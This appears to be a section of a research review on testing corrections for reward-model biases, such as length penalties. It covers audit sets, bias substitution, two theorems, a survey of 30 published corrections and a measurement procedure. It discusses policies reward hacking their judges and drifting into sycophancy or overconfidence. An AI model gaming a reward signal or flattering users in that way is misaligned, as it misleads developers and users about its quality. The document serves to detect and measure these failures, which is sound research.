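Researchers have tested these corrections in two ways. Some used the corrected judge to score a fixed set of answers, called the audit set. Others trained a policy against the judge, or selected answers with best-of-N, and examined the result. A judge can do well on the audit set and still give bad rewards during training, because a trained policy writes answers unlike those in the audit set. Most audit metrics also measure only how the judge ranks answers, while training responds to the size of the gaps between their scores.

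### Different answers and narrower gaps

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied both effects in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They treated a strong public reward model as the true reward and used it to label preference pairs. They then trained reward models on different mixtures of pairs from UltraFeedback and pairs of answers from the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter model. For comparison, they also compressed the true reward's scores without changing the ranking.

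| Judge | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Variance of scores on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| True reward, squeezed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

A benchmark built from UltraFeedback would rank the third judge above the first, although the first ranks this policy's answers more accurately. Razin and colleagues report that judges with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's answers trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

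The squeezed judge made no ranking errors, yet the policy improved more slowly with it than with less accurate judges. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the judge's scores and −0.51 with its accuracy on UltraFeedback. The second correlation is negative partly because one of the few judges compared was built to be perfectly accurate but to improve the policy slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain (0.94). Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where policies could begin to exploit a judge's errors.

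A correction can shrink the range of the judge's scores without removing its length bias. Halving every score, for example, acts like doubling the KL penalty coefficient β, so answers lengthen less even though the bias remains. A control run that trains against the original judge with β doubled can test for this. If it limits length equally well and gives answers of the same quality, the correction has done no more than a stronger KL penalty would.

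GRPO usually rescales scores within each group, so halving every score has no effect on the rescaled scores. When a correction removes only the length part of the score, the rescaling enlarges whatever remains, including any other cues.

Audit scores still give some indication of how good the resulting policy will be. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models generally led to better policies, but that reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of considerably different quality. The link was stronger for best-of-N than for PPO. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), four reward models from the same family as the policy scored between 60.0 and 68.7 on the benchmark, while the policies trained on them with PPO scored between 59.5 and 60.4. Reward models from another family, or trained on other kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N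 but lagged in PPO.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that its scores track best-of-N and PPO results much better than other benchmarks do. Even if independent tests confirm this, a benchmark that predicts overall quality would not measure changes in individual cues.

### The outcomes to tell apart

Lamparth and colleagues compare policies trained on the original judge with policies trained on the corrected one. They classify the correction by how much the true reward changed and whether any surface cue other than the target changed.

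| Change in true reward | Other cues stay the same | Another cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution, neutral |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution, harmful |

The length penalty that made a Llama policy overconfident and less accurate belongs in the bottom right cell. The re-test of Huang and colleagues' calibration is harder to place because the pooled link between score and length nearly disappeared, but answers got worse in some settings. The re-test also didn't measure other cues.

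If the developer fits the correction on an audit set, the outcome also depends on that set. Lamparth and colleagues call this audit-distribution sensitivity. They detect it by fitting the correction on two or more audit sets and checking whether the trained policies fall in the same cell.

### Two theorems

Lamparth and colleagues state in their first theorem that no score computed on the audit set, even one that uses the true reward of every audit answer, can distinguish between success, success with a side effect, bias substitution and overcorrection.

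The proof uses the model from the previous section, in which an answer's length, a second cue and its quality follow bell curves. The judge's score is the sum of these three features with equal weight, and the correction subtracts length. In the audit set the three features are uncorrelated. Lamparth and colleagues consider four starting policies that differ only in how their answers' length correlates with the other two features. The judge, the correction and the audit set are the same in all four cases, so the audit scores are too.

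The trained policies nevertheless differ. At β = 0.5, the correction raises the true reward by 1 if a policy's longer answers tend to be worse (a correlation of −0.5) and lowers it by 1 if they tend to be better (0.5). It does not change the second cue if that cue is unrelated to length, and shifts it by 1 if their correlation is 0.5 or −0.5. All four combinations are possible. In the published proof the second cue falls, which a developer might welcome, but the argument also works if the sign of the cue's correlation is reversed, which makes the cue rise.

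The theorem shows that an audit can mislead, but its proof uses four policies chosen to make that happen, so it doesn't show how often real audits mislead. The construction also requires the audit set to differ from the starting policy's own answers. If a developer audits those answers and knows β, weighting each one by exp(r/β) gives an estimate of what the optimal policy would write, without any training.

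This shortcut works only for weak optimization. In the previous section's first worked example, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.53 and β was 0.5. A few very high-scoring answers would receive nearly all the weight, so 10,000 sampled answers would carry about as much information as one.

The second theorem states that measuring the trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. The cells of the table depend on the changes in true reward and in the other cues, and each change is the difference between the averages over the two policies' answers. A developer can compute these averages and look up the cell. Because the comparison needs only the two policies, it also works for corrections built into the DPO loss, which may have no corrected score to audit.

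The result nearly restates the definitions. It assumes that the developer can measure true reward and has listed every surface cue, and neither assumption holds for essays or advice.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues applied this classification to 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to establish success.

True reward fell in at least one setting in five of the works, those by Singhal, Park, Bu, Huang and Fein with their respective colleagues. However, the drop for Huang's and Fein's methods appeared only in re-tests by Lamparth and colleagues, and Park's drop was too small to be statistically significant.

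Another twelve measured the answers of trained or selected policies and reported gains, but not what happened to other cues. Lamparth and colleagues consider harmful bias substitution possible even in these works, presumably because a judge's win rate can rise while true quality falls. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of a policy's answers, so nobody can classify them. No work in the survey measured how confident the trained policies sounded, even though a length penalty discourages caveats.

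The survey and the theory come from the same paper, and Lamparth and Fein also co-wrote a paper on one of the surveyed methods. Most of the surveyed works predate this standard, so a missing measurement does not mean that a correction failed. Another group could check the survey by independently classifying the same 30 works.

### A test procedure

Lamparth and colleagues recommend running the corrected judge in best-of-N or a short training run, with at least two starting policies of different lineages, such as one Llama model and one Qwen model. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama policies against four public reward models and found that the best reward model differed between policies, which supports testing more than one. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the largest rise in its own reward without a matching rise in true reward, so a rise in training reward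 isn't good evidence that a correction worked.

Best-of-N takes less compute than a training run and suits a first check, but it depends only on how the judge ranks responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a judge with no ranking errors is always optimal for best-of-N, so the squeezed judge would have passed this check. Finding a problem with the scale of the rewards requires a short training run.

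For each starting policy, the developer needs one policy trained on the original judge and one trained on the corrected judge, preferably with several random seeds. Lamparth and colleagues ask researchers to track length, confidence and sycophancy. Formatting should be tracked too, because most of Soumik's judges strongly favoured markdown.

| Cue | What to measure in both policies' answers | What the measure can miss |
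|---|---|---|
| Length | Average tokens, overall and by type of prompt | Whether the extra text is useful |
| Confidence | Stated confidence compared with accuracy on checkable questions | Confident tone without a stated figure |
| Sycophancy | How often the model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, and how often it sides with a user who was at fault | Flattery that doesn't change the verdict |
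| Formatting | Headings, lists and bold phrases per answer | Layouts that nobody thought to count |

A change has to be larger than chance variation to count. Lamparth and colleagues suggest a margin of about twice the standard error for a 95% level. If two policies each answer about half of a set of factual questions correctly, each needs roughly 2,100 questions before a difference of 3 percentage points exceeds that margin. Variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty.

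Small studies have wide margins of error, so they can miss a real change in a cue the correction did not target, and the correction will seem to have fewer side effects than it does. Testing several cues makes false alarms more likely. With three untargeted cues and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, at least one will appear to change about 14% of the time if the tests are independent and no cue has changed. Lamparth and colleagues accept these false alarms to miss fewer real shifts.

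The developer should also report the spread of the judge's scores before and after the correction, on the audit set and during training, and include the control run with a larger KL penalty. Finally, the developer should repeat the comparison with the correction at partial strength, for example at a quarter, a half and three quarters.

Sweeping the correction strength helps explain overcorrection. If the best answers are somewhat longer than the starting policy's but shorter than the uncorrected policy's, quality will peak at partial strength, and the developer can weaken the correction. If quality falls with every increase in strength, the correction is probably removing something useful, and no strength will fix it. The sweep also shows whether other cues grow in proportion to the correction or jump at a particular strength.

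### Cues missing from the list

No list of cues is complete. For example, nobody at OpenAI would have thought to count mentions of goblins before the launch of GPT-5.1. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that passing their test shows only "no substitution within the measured panel". They also compare only averages, so they could miss a change in confidence if a policy became blunter on medical questions and more hesitant on legal ones.

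A developer could look for unlisted cues by training a simple classifier to tell the two policies' answers apart, as Wiliński and colleagues did with expert answers. If the classifier still succeeds after the developer has matched the answers on every listed cue, the answers differ in some other way. That difference could be better content, so a person would still have to read the answers.

### Gold judges

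Developers usually estimate true reward with a gold judge, a stronger model that supplies no reward during training. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the gold judge's score on medical questions began to fall around step 240, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two grew from 29 to 44 points. The gold judge cost 20 times as much per token, so the researchers used it only every 20 steps.

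They argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge can't explain this pattern, because it would shift the whole curve up or down without bending it. They concede that the test can't rule out errors that change with the policy.

A gold judge may also favor long answers. Suppose it adds 2 points for every 100 tokens of padding, and the uncorrected policy's answers are 4 points worse than the corrected policy's but contain 300 more tokens of padding. The judge then scores the uncorrected policy 2 points higher. This bias works against a length correction, so if such a judge still scores the corrected policy higher, that is fairly convincing evidence that the correction worked.

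A length penalty may make answers more assertive, and a gold judge that favours an assertive tone will score this damage as an improvement. A gold judge from another model family helps only if that family doesn't share the preference. Like AI judges, human raters tend to choose longer answers. Questions with checkable answers avoid both biases, but they cover only a small part of what people ask chat models.

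### Length-controlled win rates

Length-controlled win rates still respond to length, as Dubois and colleagues' own test with concise and detailed answers showed. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that the length-controlled win rate moved between 23% and 29% when only the instructed length changed. If a correction raises this rate by five points, the gain may therefore be no larger than a length instruction in the prompt could produce.

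The regression also needs both short and long answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. Suppose a policy always writes far more than the baseline and wins 60% of comparisons. The judge may ignore length and the policy may be better at equal length, or the judge may have a strong length bias and the policy would win only 40% at equal length. The data fit both explanations equally well. The regression has a weak penalty on the length effect, so it would choose the first explanation and leave the 60% almost unchanged. The correction is therefore least reliable for the policies whose answers have grown the most.

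*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many prompts have no single right length. A request for information about a tennis player, for example, could call for a few sentences or several pages. The paper therefore adds a word limit to each AlpacaEval prompt, equal to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and uses that answer as the baseline. A model loses automatically if it exceeds the limit. Otherwise, a judge compares its answer with the baseline without seeing the limit.

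Giving the corrected and uncorrected policies the same word limits would compare their quality at similar lengths without a regression to adjust for length. But the score would also depend on how well each policy obeys the limits. One version of GPT-4 Turbo broke them 49% of the time and won 29% of its comparisons, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct broke them 10% of the time and won 39%. A test with word limits also doesn't show how much a policy writes without them, so the developer still has to count tokens on ordinary prompts.
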